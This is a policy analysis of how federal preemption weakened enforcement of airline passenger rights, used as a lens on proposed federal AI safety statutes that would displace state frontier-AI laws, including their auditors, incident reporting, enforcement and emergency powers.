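American passengers have generally had no right to compensation for delays, though European passengers have had one since 2005. In December 2024, six weeks before the Biden administration left office, the Department of Transportation published *Airline Passenger Rights* (2024), an advance notice of proposed rulemaking that asked whether airlines should have to pay passengers cash for serious disruptions they caused, as well as provide meals, hotels and free rebooking.

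The new administration dropped the idea on 17 November 2025 and gave its reasons in the Department of Transportation's *Airline Passenger Rights; Withdrawal* (2025). One reason was that the Department concluded it had no legal authority to require the payments themselves. The 2024 statute required it to make airlines adopt policies on reimbursing meals and hotels, but the section containing that requirement stated that it gave the Department no additional powers.

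The Department's other reasons are easier to dispute. Airlines for America and the international airline association estimated the cost at $5 billion a year or more, while AirHelp, a company that files compensation claims for passengers, put it at under a dollar a ticket. Both sides had money at stake. US airlines carry about a billion passengers a year, so the industry's estimate comes to about $5 a passenger, which is noticeable but hardly ruinous. The evidence on whether the European law makes flights more punctual is mixed, with one study finding an important effect and another a marginal one at best. The Department took this as a reason not to regulate, though compensation also helps passengers whose flights are late anyway.

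The Department also argued that airlines were already treating passengers well by choice. The ten largest all guaranteed meals and free rebooking on their own flights when they caused a long disruption, and nine guaranteed a hotel. Four offered credits, vouchers or miles as compensation, but none guaranteed cash. The Department justified leaving such matters to the airlines by citing the 1978 policy of "maximum reliance on competitive market forces". The Second Circuit had earlier relied on the same policy when it stopped New York from requiring water on stranded planes.

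Even airlines' voluntary promises depend on how the Department of Transportation defines an airline's fault. When the FAA ordered airlines to cut flights at 40 airports during a government shutdown, the Department's *Reporting of Causes of Flight Delays and Cancellations* confirmed that passengers could still get refunds but that the promises of meals and hotels did not apply. In September 2026 the Department issued a final rule that stops counting ten more causes as the airline's fault, including cyberattacks, the removal of unruly passengers and some unscheduled maintenance. The Department acknowledged in *Cause of Airline Delay and Cancellation Categories* (2026) that airlines would probably provide fewer meals, hotel rooms and vouchers as a result.

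Congress had listed the ten causes in the 2024 act and left the Department no discretion, so the Department skipped public comment. FlyersRights (2026) and four other groups demanded that it withdraw the rule. The Department had already postponed the start from 19 October to 1 February 2027 at the request of Airlines for America, which wanted more time to set up the reporting, according to Vasile (2026), in *DOT Delays Rule Change Governing Airline Responsibility for Flight Disruptions*.

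### The airlines' wish list

In April 2025 the Department asked the public which of its rules it should cut. Airlines for America, a trade association, answered with a 93-page document calling for the "re-deregulation" of the industry, according to *Infuriating*, an angry post on the blog One Mile at a Time. The association wanted the Department to drop the 2024 refund rules and its plans on family seating and reimbursement, and to limit its monthly report, which compares airlines' delays and complaints, to what the law requires. It argued that airlines had already proved their commitment to customers.

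The airlines have got some of what they asked for. The table shows where the main rules stood in early December 2026.

| Subject | Origin | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Three-hour tarmac limit | Department rule, 2009 | In force |
| Compensation for overbooking | Board rule; higher limits from 2008 | In force |
| Full-fare advertising | Board rule, 1984; stricter from 2011 | Proposal to loosen or repeal, July 2026 |
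| Refunds for cancelled flights | Department rule, then statute, 2024 | In force |
| Disclosure of extra fees | Department rule, 2024 | Cancelled by the Fifth Circuit, February 2026 |
| Cash compensation for delays | Advance notice, December 2024 | Withdrawn, November 2025 |
| Ten causes no longer the airline's fault | Statute, 2024; Department rule, 2026 | Due to take effect 1 February 2027 |
| Ban on family seating fees | Proposed rule, 2024 | Final rule promised, December 2026 |

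Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced on 2 December that the Trump administration would complete the Biden administration's ban on charging parents extra to sit near their young children (Vasile 2026, *DOT to Ban Extra Fees For Family Seating on Flights*). The airlines had asked for the opposite, but Congress had told the Department in 2024 to propose such a rule.

### One regulator for every state

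National rules have served some passengers better than state laws would have. The tarmac limit protects passengers in Boise as much as those at Kennedy airport. New York's law covered only people on planes in New York, and many other legislatures might never have passed a similar law. Airlines also had a single limit to plan around, which probably helped them reduce the extra cancellations.

The weakness is that passengers everywhere depend on one agency, whose priorities change with the president. The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *DOT Signals Deregulatory Shift for Aviation Consumer Protection* counts the Department's recent proposals among the clearest signs yet of a deregulatory agenda for passenger protection. Most of the reversals concern rules the Department made or considered on its own initiative. Duties that Congress had written into statute, such as the duty to pay refunds, outlasted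 the change of administration.

Party explains only part of this record. The Bush administration began the work on tarmac delays and doubled the compensation for overbooking, while President Biden signed the act that excused airlines for the ten causes. The fee rule might have survived longer if Biden's Department had let the public comment on its study.

The effects that state regulation would have had are much harder to judge. New York's law did not last long enough for anyone to measure its effects, and the other states' bills never took effect. Airlines might have cancelled more flights from the strictest states or adopted the strictest standard everywhere. They might also have asked for a federal limit sooner, to avoid ten different state limits. The Department's first notice came after New York's law, but the same stranded planes had prompted both, so the order of events doesn't show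 that the state pushed the Department to act.

The state bills differed. Pennsylvania's would have let passengers off the plane, as the federal rule later did, and Michigan's would have required an airline to put them on the next available route. The Department still has no general rule like Michigan's, and no state has been able to test whether one would work.

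## Who could enforce passengers' rights

The Department of Transportation writes most of the rules that protect airline passengers and is nearly the only body that can enforce them. Suppose an airline cancels a flight and refuses to refund a $300 ticket. The passenger's state attorney general cannot sue under state consumer law, because the airline clause preempts it. The passenger cannot sue under the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, because courts have found no private right of action in it. A complaint to the Department may lead to a fine, but the Department cannot order the airline to pay the passenger. The passenger can still sue for breach of contract, but few people would bother to do so over $300.

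### No right to sue under the federal ban

Under *49 USC 41712*, which contains the ban, the Secretary of Transportation "may investigate" on the Department's own initiative or after a complaint from an airline or ticket agent. The provision does not mention passenger complaints, and a federal appeals court held in 1975 that passengers cannot sue under it.

Iris Statland sued American Airlines under a neighboring provision, on behalf of thousands of customers, after she canceled a ticket. The ticket carried a 10% cancellation penalty, and American also kept 10% of the federal tax she had paid, or $1.25. She argued that nothing in the ticket allowed this. In *Statland v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1993), the Seventh Circuit ruled against her. It reasoned that Congress had given an agency a power without creating rights for any group of people. Customers benefit from most laws that regulate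 a business, so if benefiting were enough to let them sue, they could sue under nearly all of those laws. The court also held that federal law preempted her state claims. That left only the Department able to challenge the practice, and she could not force it to act.

Courts have read the 1986 law against disability discrimination by airlines the same way. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, rejected a suit by a Delta passenger who uses a wheelchair and whose son had to carry her to the restroom during a flight. In a 2018 case under the same law, summarized by Severson & Werson, the Ninth Circuit held that judges could not create a remedy Congress had chosen to leave out, even though the Department had not been investigating the merits of complaints because it lacked money and staff.

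### What happens to a complaint

In 2020 the Department's consumer protection office had 16 attorneys and 14 analysts and consumer specialists, according to GAO's *Aviation Consumer Protection* (2020). An analyst classifies each complaint, forwards it to the airline for a reply, and may refer a serious or repeated violation to the attorneys. The office does not represent the person who complained. If the attorneys find a violation, they usually send a warning letter or negotiate a consent order, a settlement in which the airline agrees to stop the violation and, in most cases, to pay a penalty.

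From 2008 to 2019 the Department negotiated 380 consent orders, while administrative law judges decided only two cases. Officials told GAO that settlements serve passengers better, because a judge can only impose a fine payable to the Treasury, whereas in a settlement an airline can agree to compensate passengers. But the airline has to agree to that compensation, and passengers have no part in the negotiation.

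The office processed more than 173,000 complaints in those twelve years and identified about 8,100 possible violations. The share is low partly because the rules cover little. Delays and other flight problems, the largest category, accounted for more than 53,000 complaints but only 315 possible violations, since a late flight usually breaks no federal rule.

The table combines GAO's figures with complaint totals from the Department of Transportation's *Report to the White House Competition Council* (2021). The penalty totals include amounts that airlines could offset with credits or would owe only if they broke the rules again.

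| Year | Complaints | Investigations opened | Consent orders | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 20,170 | 222 | 15 | $2.4 million |
| 2016 | 17,908 | 256 | 28 | $6.4 million |
| 2017 | 18,148 | 287 | 19 | $3.2 million |
| 2018 | 15,544 | 294 | 17 | $1.8 million |
| 2019 | 15,332 | 165 | 8 | $2.5 million |

Consent orders had peaked at 62 in 2012. Officials said they had not changed their approach and that clearer rules, for example on fare advertising, had reduced violations. The drop was steepest in small penalties and in orders against non-airline companies such as travel agents, which fits that explanation. But the office also stopped its in-depth inspections of airline headquarters after September 2016, partly because its staff were busy with other work. It was unclear whether enforcement was working, because the Department had not finished developing ways to measure it.

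### The refund backlog

The pandemic overwhelmed this system. In 2020 the Department received 102,561 complaints, nearly seven times as many as the year before, and 89,518 of them were about refunds. Many airlines had canceled flights and offered vouchers instead of the cash they owed.

In April 2020 the Department reminded airlines that they still had to pay refunds. It also said it would not penalize airlines that had issued vouchers instead, as long as they told passengers about their right to a refund and corrected their policies. This leniency may have been reasonable when airlines had almost no customers, and at least nine airlines changed their policies. But passengers could not sue under the federal rule while the Department waited.

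By September 2021 the Department had opened investigations of 20 airlines, and 18 were still pending, covering about 30,100 complaints. It had closed the United case after the airline paid thousands of people it had first turned down. It had filed a formal complaint against Air Canada, alleging 5,110 violations in which passengers waited five to thirteen months for their money.

The Department of Transportation reported in early 2023 that it had fined eight airlines a total of $11.925 million over two years, and that they had paid more than $1 billion in refunds. The fines of 2022 were the largest in the history of its consumer protection office. The refunds were a success for a small office, since few of these passengers would have sued on their own. Still, the fines came to about 1% of the refunds, so an airline short of cash in 2020 had in effect borrowed from its customers at a low cost.

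### The Southwest penalty and the waivers

In December 2022 Southwest Airlines canceled thousands of flights after a winter storm and stranded more than two million people. A year later the Department of Transportation announced a $140 million penalty, which Fortune (2023) reported was the largest it had ever imposed on an airline for violating consumer protection law.

Southwest owed the Treasury only $35 million of that, in three installments. The Department credited the airline with $33 million for frequent-flyer points it had already given to affected passengers, and $72 million for promising to issue $90 million in vouchers to future passengers over three years.

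The Department of Transportation's *Secretary Buttigieg Launches Bipartisan Partnership with State Attorneys General* (2024) compares more than $164 million in penalties since 2021 with less than $71 million in the previous 25 years. Southwest accounts for $140 million of the more recent total. The other cases brought in about $24 million in three years, still more per year than in the earlier period.

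On 5 December 2025 the Department of Transportation, by then under President Trump, waived the last $11 million Southwest owed. *Order 2025-12-4* (2025) credits the airline for spending $112.4 million on the center that manages its flights. Since 2022, Southwest had risen from sixth to third among the ten largest airlines in punctuality, and from eighth to third in completing scheduled flights. The Department argued that passengers gain more from better operations than from a payment to the Treasury.

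That is a fair point about fines, but Southwest had already spent the money, so the credit could not have persuaded it to. The airline also had its own reasons to avoid another collapse. It has paid $24 million in cash on the $140 million penalty and still owes the vouchers.

*A stunning reversal for airline consumer rights* (Elliott, 2026) describes similar relief for two other airlines. American still owed almost $17 million of a $50 million penalty for mishandling wheelchairs and failing to assist disabled passengers. The Department let it spend the money on lifts, tracking software and mobile devices instead. In April 2026 the Department canceled a $162,500 payment due from Frontier, partly in return for improvements to the notifications in the airline's app. The three waivers total nearly $28 million.

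In January 2023, the Department of Transportation (2023) promised "to intensify enforcement actions" for violations that caused significant harm. The Department's *Notice Regarding Investigatory and Enforcement Policies and Procedures* (2026) proposed to replace that policy with one under which the office would rely first on warning letters and consider penalties when violations are "widespread, systemic, egregious, or intentional". In May 2024, Congress raised the maximum penalty for large companies from $41,477 to $75,000 per violation, but a higher maximum makes little difference if the agency rarely imposes a penalty.

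By mid-2026 the Department had assessed no consumer penalties against airlines that year, according to Elliott. It received 6,448 complaints in May, 1,881 of them about refunds. On one day in June it closed ten formal complaints without action, including four refund demands from 2020. A complaint does not prove a violation, but it is hard to believe that none of these involved one serious enough to fine.

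### What the states asked for

State officials had asked for a role for years. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, publicly urged the Secretary of Transportation in 2020 to act on unpaid refunds because his office had no authority to do so, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Applauds USDOT for Partnering with State Attorneys General* (2024). The limits on state power extend beyond refunds. California sued Delta in 2012 because its app had no privacy policy, and JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that a state appeals court ruled in 2016 that the airline clause preempted the suit.

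In August 2022, 38 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress that the Department was not protecting passengers adequately. They asked for the power to enforce state and federal consumer protection laws against airlines, according to the Congressional Research Service. Letting states enforce their own laws could subject airlines to different rules in different places, while letting them enforce only federal rules would add enforcers but no new requirements.

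Congress granted neither. Senator Ed Markey proposed giving attorneys general a role, but the aviation law of May 2024 left it out.

The Department offered a substitute in April 2024 by signing agreements with 18 attorneys general, from 15 states, the District of Columbia and two territories. Each state investigates the complaints it receives and makes a preliminary finding on whether an airline has broken federal rules. It can then refer the case to the Department for priority review. It can also report an airline that ignores its questions, and it gets access to the Department's complaint database. Cozen O'Connor's *Expect Turbulence Ahead as State AGs and DOT Join Forces* explains that the Department sends the airline a letter of inquiry if it sees an apparent violation and either the referral includes more than five similar complaints or an inquiry is in the public interest.

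*Full Throttle Ahead* (2024), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says the agreements go rather far, in effect deputizing state officials to make assessments that federal law reserves for the Department. In practice the states took on investigations without gaining the power to sue. A commentary on JD Supra predicted that referrals would put "soft" pressure on the Department, which could be embarrassed if it ignored them.

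Membership later grew to 22 states and territories, and the Department of Transportation still described the partnership on its website in January 2026. It is unclear how much the states still use it. Under the new enforcement policy, the department would probably send a warning letter in response to a referral that proves a violation.

### The airlines' reply

Airlines told GAO that the Department should rely more on competition, because good service is fundamental to their business. They assign staff to answer complaints, and they use complaints to measure their performance. But competition works less well for refunds than for fares, because passengers learn how an airline handles refunds only after something goes wrong. In early 2020, so many airlines were withholding refunds that switching airlines often would not have helped.

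Passengers can also still sue for breach of contract. In 2026 a federal judge in Brooklyn let two JetBlue customers proceed with a contract suit over security fees on tickets they had canceled, according to Law360's *JetBlue Flyers' TSA Securities Fees Suit Not Preempted*. Statland had a similar complaint, but she lost two years before the Supreme Court confirmed, in the AAdvantage case, that contract claims survive preemption.

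A passenger with a small contract claim can take it to small-claims court, which is cheap and does not require a lawyer. One of Elliott's readers, a lawyer, says he has never seen such a case against a travel company reach trial. That is one person's impression, and airlines may settle because a refund costs less than sending someone to court. A settlement or a win helps the passenger who sued but does not oblige the airline to treat other passengers differently.

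The airlines have a stronger case for a single enforcer. Fifty attorneys general could interpret a federal rule differently, and an airline that had settled with the Department could face another suit over the same conduct. More enforcers might also make companies less candid. In 2017 the Department fined United $80,000 for misreporting how many animals it had carried, an error the airline had found in its own audit. Industry representatives cited this to GAO as a reason not to disclose errors, although officials said United had disclosed this one only after they asked. An AI law that depends on developers to report their own incidents would have the same problem.

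### What a preemption statute should say about enforcement

Courts will not supply a right to sue that Congress left out, even when the federal agency fails to enforce the law. A statute that displaces state AI laws therefore has to say who else may enforce the federal rules. Congress can set one national rule and still allow more than one enforcer. Noll (2026), in *State Attorneys General Can Enforce Federal Laws the Executive Branch Won’t*, describes states using antitrust law against companies that the federal executive has left alone, which they can do because federal antitrust law expressly lets them sue. Congress could give states the same right under an AI statute and require them to sue in federal court, which would limit conflicting interpretations.

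The remedy should fit the harm. An airline passenger mostly needs money back, so a fine paid to the Treasury is a poor substitute. When an AI developer skips a required safety test, there may be nobody to compensate yet, so a court order to run the test would be more useful than damages. The statute should also specify whether an agency can forgive a penalty after imposing it, and what the company must do in return.

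Congress should also decide what happens if the agency does nothing. Under the Clean Water Act, for example, a citizen who gives 60 days' notice can sue a polluter unless the government is already diligently prosecuting the case in court. A similar provision for AI would let the federal agency keep control of any case it was willing to pursue, which answers much of the airlines' objection to multiple enforcers. But the statute would have to define what counts as pursuing a case, or an agency could block a state's suit by sending the company a warning letter.

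## What federal oversight would replace state AI laws

Federal law gives the airline regulator broad powers to protect passengers but rarely requires it to use them. An AI statute that displaces state laws could do the same. How much such a statute protects the public depends on who the regulator is, which duties are mandatory and when they start, who funds the work, who can enforce the rules, and what happens if the regulator does nothing.

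The 2025 moratorium named no regulator and imposed no safety duties on developers. It would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. The 2026 proposals would create federal duties, but some could start long after the state laws were preempted.

### The June draft

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act based most of its safety duties on state laws. Roll Call (2026) reported that a document from Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", and Bullock found that parts of the draft repeat California's SB 53 almost word for word. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework. All frontier developers would have to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.

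The regulator would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The draft would move the Center out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that does not regulate, and authorize $100 million a year for it, which Congress would still have to appropriate. The Center would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo a review every six months. The auditors would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate, which the Illinois audit does not do.

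In other respects the draft asked for less than some states do. Developers would have 15 days to report an incident, the longest period that any of the three states allows. But the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. The theft of a model would count even if nobody was injured, whereas the state laws would not count it.

State attorneys general could sue alongside the federal government, a right they do not have against airlines, but it was less clear what they could sue over. Bullock notes that the draft would penalize a developer for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations.

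### The argument for federal capacity

Bullock argues that the same duties would achieve more under a federal regulator than a state one. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its precautions briefly and in general terms, and Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand a better one. The June draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for these frameworks.

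The Illinois audits have a similar weakness. The state's act does not expressly let any agency write rules for auditors, and the audited company pays for the audit. Bullock expects auditors to compete for customers by causing as little trouble as possible, with only the uncertain threat of a later lawsuit to discourage rubber-stamping. A federal agency could set conflict-of-interest rules and revoke bad auditors' licenses. New York's new office can write rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator could supervise California software companies as closely as the Commerce Department could.

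Another, longer-term reason is that AI may become a serious national security problem within ten years, and possibly within two. Bullock believes that only the federal government could manage such a problem, and that it should start building expertise now because doing so will take more than a few months.

This is a strong argument for federal duties and a weaker one for preemption, because the Commerce Department could build its expertise while the state laws stayed in force. A capable agency may also leave its powers unused. The Department of Transportation had the authority to limit tarmac delays for more than two decades before it did so. Bullock concedes that much depends on the Commerce Department doing a decent job, and that its secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. Even so, Bullock thinks it may be worth having the legal powers in place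 for when the government wants to use them.

### Three tiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. Its duties increase with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours to law enforcement if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
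- A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and report regularly on the risks of using its own models internally. "Large" means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- A very large frontier developer must also hire a licensed verifier, who judges whether its precautions are adequate and reports at least every six months. This tier starts at more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

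The federal test would cover a start-up that earns little but spends heavily, which the revenue test in the state laws would not. A laboratory with no revenue would still avoid the heavier duties.

The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds, including the one for computing power, but may not lower them. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so a developer may eventually build an equally dangerous model with computing power below the threshold. Congress would then have to amend the act to cover that model. States might not be able to regulate that developer in the meantime, because the bill's preemption clause also protects developers that the bill does not regulate.

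The table compares the main duties with those of the June draft and the state laws.

| | State frontier laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report due | 15 days in California; 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Theft of a model reportable without injury | No | Yes | Yes |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, yearly from 2028 | Every six months, by a licensed auditor | Yearly; the largest developers also need a licensed verifier |
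| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | For reports of violations of federal law | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million; $3 million for later ones in New York and Illinois | $1 million a day | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
| Dedicated money | New York charges large developers | $100 million a year authorized | Registration fee only |

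The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the state laws on incidents and audits, but it omits the June draft's whistleblower section. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence and have no protection against being fired for it. California's protection would probably survive the preemption clause, and most of the relevant employees live there, but the federal bill would add no protection for those in other states.

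The bill also keeps much of the weakness that Bullock found in the draft's audits. A very large developer has 14 days to tell its verifier in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations, and the verifier gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not clearly require the developer to follow the recommendations, so a developer that disagreed could answer on time and change nothing, unless the risk was imminent.

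Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, unless an injured person could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The bill relies instead on licensing. The Under Secretary must revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored it. That may work well if the Under Secretary is vigilant, but if not, the immunity would leave no outside check on a careless verifier.

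### When the federal duties would start

The preemption clause has no delayed start date, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. Most of the federal duties would come later. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules for frameworks and verifiers and set up a channel for incident reports. Large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first audits.

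If the clause displaces SB 53, a company could abandon the framework that California has required since January 2026 and break no law for up to a year. In *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute praised the bill but asked Congress not to preempt state laws until their federal replacements are ready. Air passengers in New York waited 25 months for a federal replacement. Congress could avoid such a gap by making each part of the preemption clause take effect on the same day as the federal duty that replaces the state requirement.

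If the Under Secretary missed the deadline for writing rules, large developers would still have to publish a framework after a year, because the bill itself states what one must contain. But the duty to hire a verifier begins one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with room for clients, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody would postpone the bill's most demanding requirement indefinitely. A court could order the agency to issue rules by the statutory deadline, but it could hardly order the agency to approve a particular verifier.

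A lack of money could also cause delay. The July bill authorizes no funding for the Under Secretary's office, and its only fee pays for a register of large developers. The office would have to write rules, examine verifiers and review every incident report developers send. The Department of Transportation stopped inspecting airline headquarters partly because its staff was busy.

### Who could sue

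The U.S. Attorney General could seek penalties and court orders against developers that break the rules, and so could state attorneys general who opt in. The bill gives injured people no right to sue developers under it, but its enforcement system is still much better than the one for airlines, in which states can only refer complaints to a federal agency.

Federal lawsuits would take priority over state ones. If the federal government had already sued a company over a violation, a state could not sue the same company over it. If the federal government sued later, the state's case would pause until the federal one ended, and would resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A warning letter to the developer would not block a state, because only a lawsuit has this effect. The federal government could still settle its lawsuit for a small sum, and if a court entered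 the settlement as a final judgment, the state's case would probably end too.

The bill has states opt in under regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue but is not required to. If the Under Secretary never issued them, a developer could argue that no state had validly opted in and that none could sue. Changing "may" to "shall" and adding a deadline would fix this, as would letting states opt in by letter until the regulations exist.

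### Emergency orders

None of the three state laws lets officials stop a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have this power from the day of enactment.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step if the danger was too imminent to wait. The company could then ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days and show adequate evidence for the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C. Breaking an order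 could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

These limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the public has no protection if the Secretary fails to issue a needed one. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary does not have to act. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so it matters more who runs the Commerce Department. An official could perhaps get around this by citing a different danger, such as a national security threat too small to meet the bill's definition of catastrophe.

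### The drafts of November and December

The newest proposals would give the federal government more power while leaving stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the draft SAFE AI Act, and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

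The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on private verifiers, as the July bill would.

The SAFE AI Act would go further by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use, so companies could no longer choose a lenient auditor. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could also require developers to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research, a power that no existing state law comes close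 to granting.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. It would do less harm than a similar delay in the July FRONTIER Act because the SAFE AI Act sets a floor, so California could keep enforcing SB 53 in the meantime and the Illinois audits would begin in 2028 as planned. If the Commerce Department never used some of its new powers, the public would lose those federal protections but keep the state ones.

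This addresses most of the problems that preemption caused for airline passengers, but developers would have to comply with both sets of rules, which Republicans may not accept. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, and the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a sponsor from each party.

### What would govern if Congress added nothing

If Congress barred state AI laws without enacting federal duties, courts could still apply general law. The moratorium would probably have allowed negligence and product liability suits. But developers have argued that product liability and the duty of care don't apply to chatbots, and that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal trial judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a chatbot her son had used before killing himself. The judge was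 not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. The ruling does not bind other courts.

These suits also concern harm to users, but most victims of a catastrophe would have no relationship with the developer. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so such victims would not have to deal with some of these arguments.

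The Federal Trade Commission could act against a developer that lied about its safety tests. Its ban on unfair or deceptive practices is the model for the airline provision and has similar weaknesses. Injured people cannot sue under the ban. The Commission does not have to pursue a complaint and generally cannot fine a company for a first violation. It would have little basis for a case against a developer that made no promises about safety.

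Developers' voluntary promises would therefore matter more. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Later reports list SpaceX in place of xAI. The four-point accord focuses on independent audits and internal controls.

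The accord at first had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines for its four central goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). By the end of the month each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Control standards and board reviews are to follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). So these companies may have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026).

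Two weeks before the signing, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor. The airlines' voluntary commitments of 1999 support their view, because those commitments helped prevent tougher legislation. The AI accord could do the same if Congress treats it as a substitute for a statute.

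The executive branch can also act without an AI statute. In June 2026 Trump ordered a system of voluntary pre-release reviews of advanced models' hacking abilities, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). Bullock adds that the National Security Agency was to lead the program.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further and used its export control powers to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime and objects that officials improvised it from powers not designed for AI, relied on a legal basis that may not hold up, and gave the company no due process.

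Whether or not the order was justified, it shows that the federal government can stop a model without a new law. But the government might not do so next time, because no statute sets a standard for danger or requires anyone to test for it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have demanded the evidence and a decision within 30 days. The bill's emergency procedure would have helped the public less, because the same department would still have decided whether to start it.

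## How preemption has been extended, narrowed or ended

Congress would be writing an AI preemption clause early in the technology's history and would probably get some of it wrong. Unless the clause expired, Congress could correct the mistake only by passing another law. Congress has never restored the states' power to protect airline passengers. It put an end date on a ban on internet access taxes and improved the wording twice when it renewed the ban. In banking, a federal agency displaced state lending laws without a vote in Congress, and Congress partly reversed the agency's action after a financial crisis.

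### The airline clause since 1978

Congress extended the clause before it considered narrowing it. In 1991 a federal appeals court held that the clause protected Federal Express, which was legally an airline, from California's regulation of its trucking. Its competitor UPS was legally a trucking company, so California could still regulate it. Trucking companies asked for equal treatment, and in 1994, when 41 jurisdictions still regulated trucking within their borders, Congress gave them the same protection. If AI developers get preemption, companies that build products on other companies' models could also ask for equal treatment.

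Congress has since narrowed the trucking clause. In 1995 it let states regulate the price of towing a car without the owner's consent, and in 2005 it let them require written permission from the property owner before such a tow. The 2005 law also dealt with moving companies that refused to unload customers' furniture until the customers paid more. It let state attorneys general enforce the federal consumer rules for interstate movers in federal court. In 2022, 38 attorneys general asked for similar power over airlines.

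That year the American Economic Liberties Project, the antimonopoly group behind McGee's testimony, also published a model bill in *How to Address the Air Travel Crisis*. The bill would make federal airline rules a floor and let state attorneys general and passengers enforce them. Passengers would receive their actual losses or $50 per violation, whichever was greater. If an airline knowingly broke the rules, a court could award triple the losses or up to $2,500 per violation, whichever was greater. The bill would also void contract terms that force passengers into private arbitration or forbid class actions.

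Ruden (2022), in *New Legislation to Eliminate the Airlines' Liability Shield*, lists the Consumer Federation of America, Public Citizen and the Business Travel Coalition among the bill's supporters. Ruden expected the airlines to oppose it strongly. The attorneys general had proposed a narrower change, though they also wanted to move federal enforcement from the Department of Transportation to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission.

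The model bill goes too far in letting states adopt "any standard related to prices, routes, or services" that is at least as strict as the federal one. No federal standard limits ordinary air fares, so Texas could again require airlines to get its approval for fares between Dallas and Houston. Congress set out to prevent this in 1978. An amendment could instead exempt state laws on deception, refunds and the treatment of passengers while keeping the ban on state control of fares and routes.

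Repeal would also do less than its supporters expect for people injured on flights. The American Economic Liberties Project cites a case in which an appeals court overturned an award of more than $2 million to four passengers hurt in turbulence. But that court based its decision on implied preemption arising from federal control of aviation safety, not on the airline clause. It still allowed the passengers to seek damages, as long as the jury judged the crew by federal safety standards.

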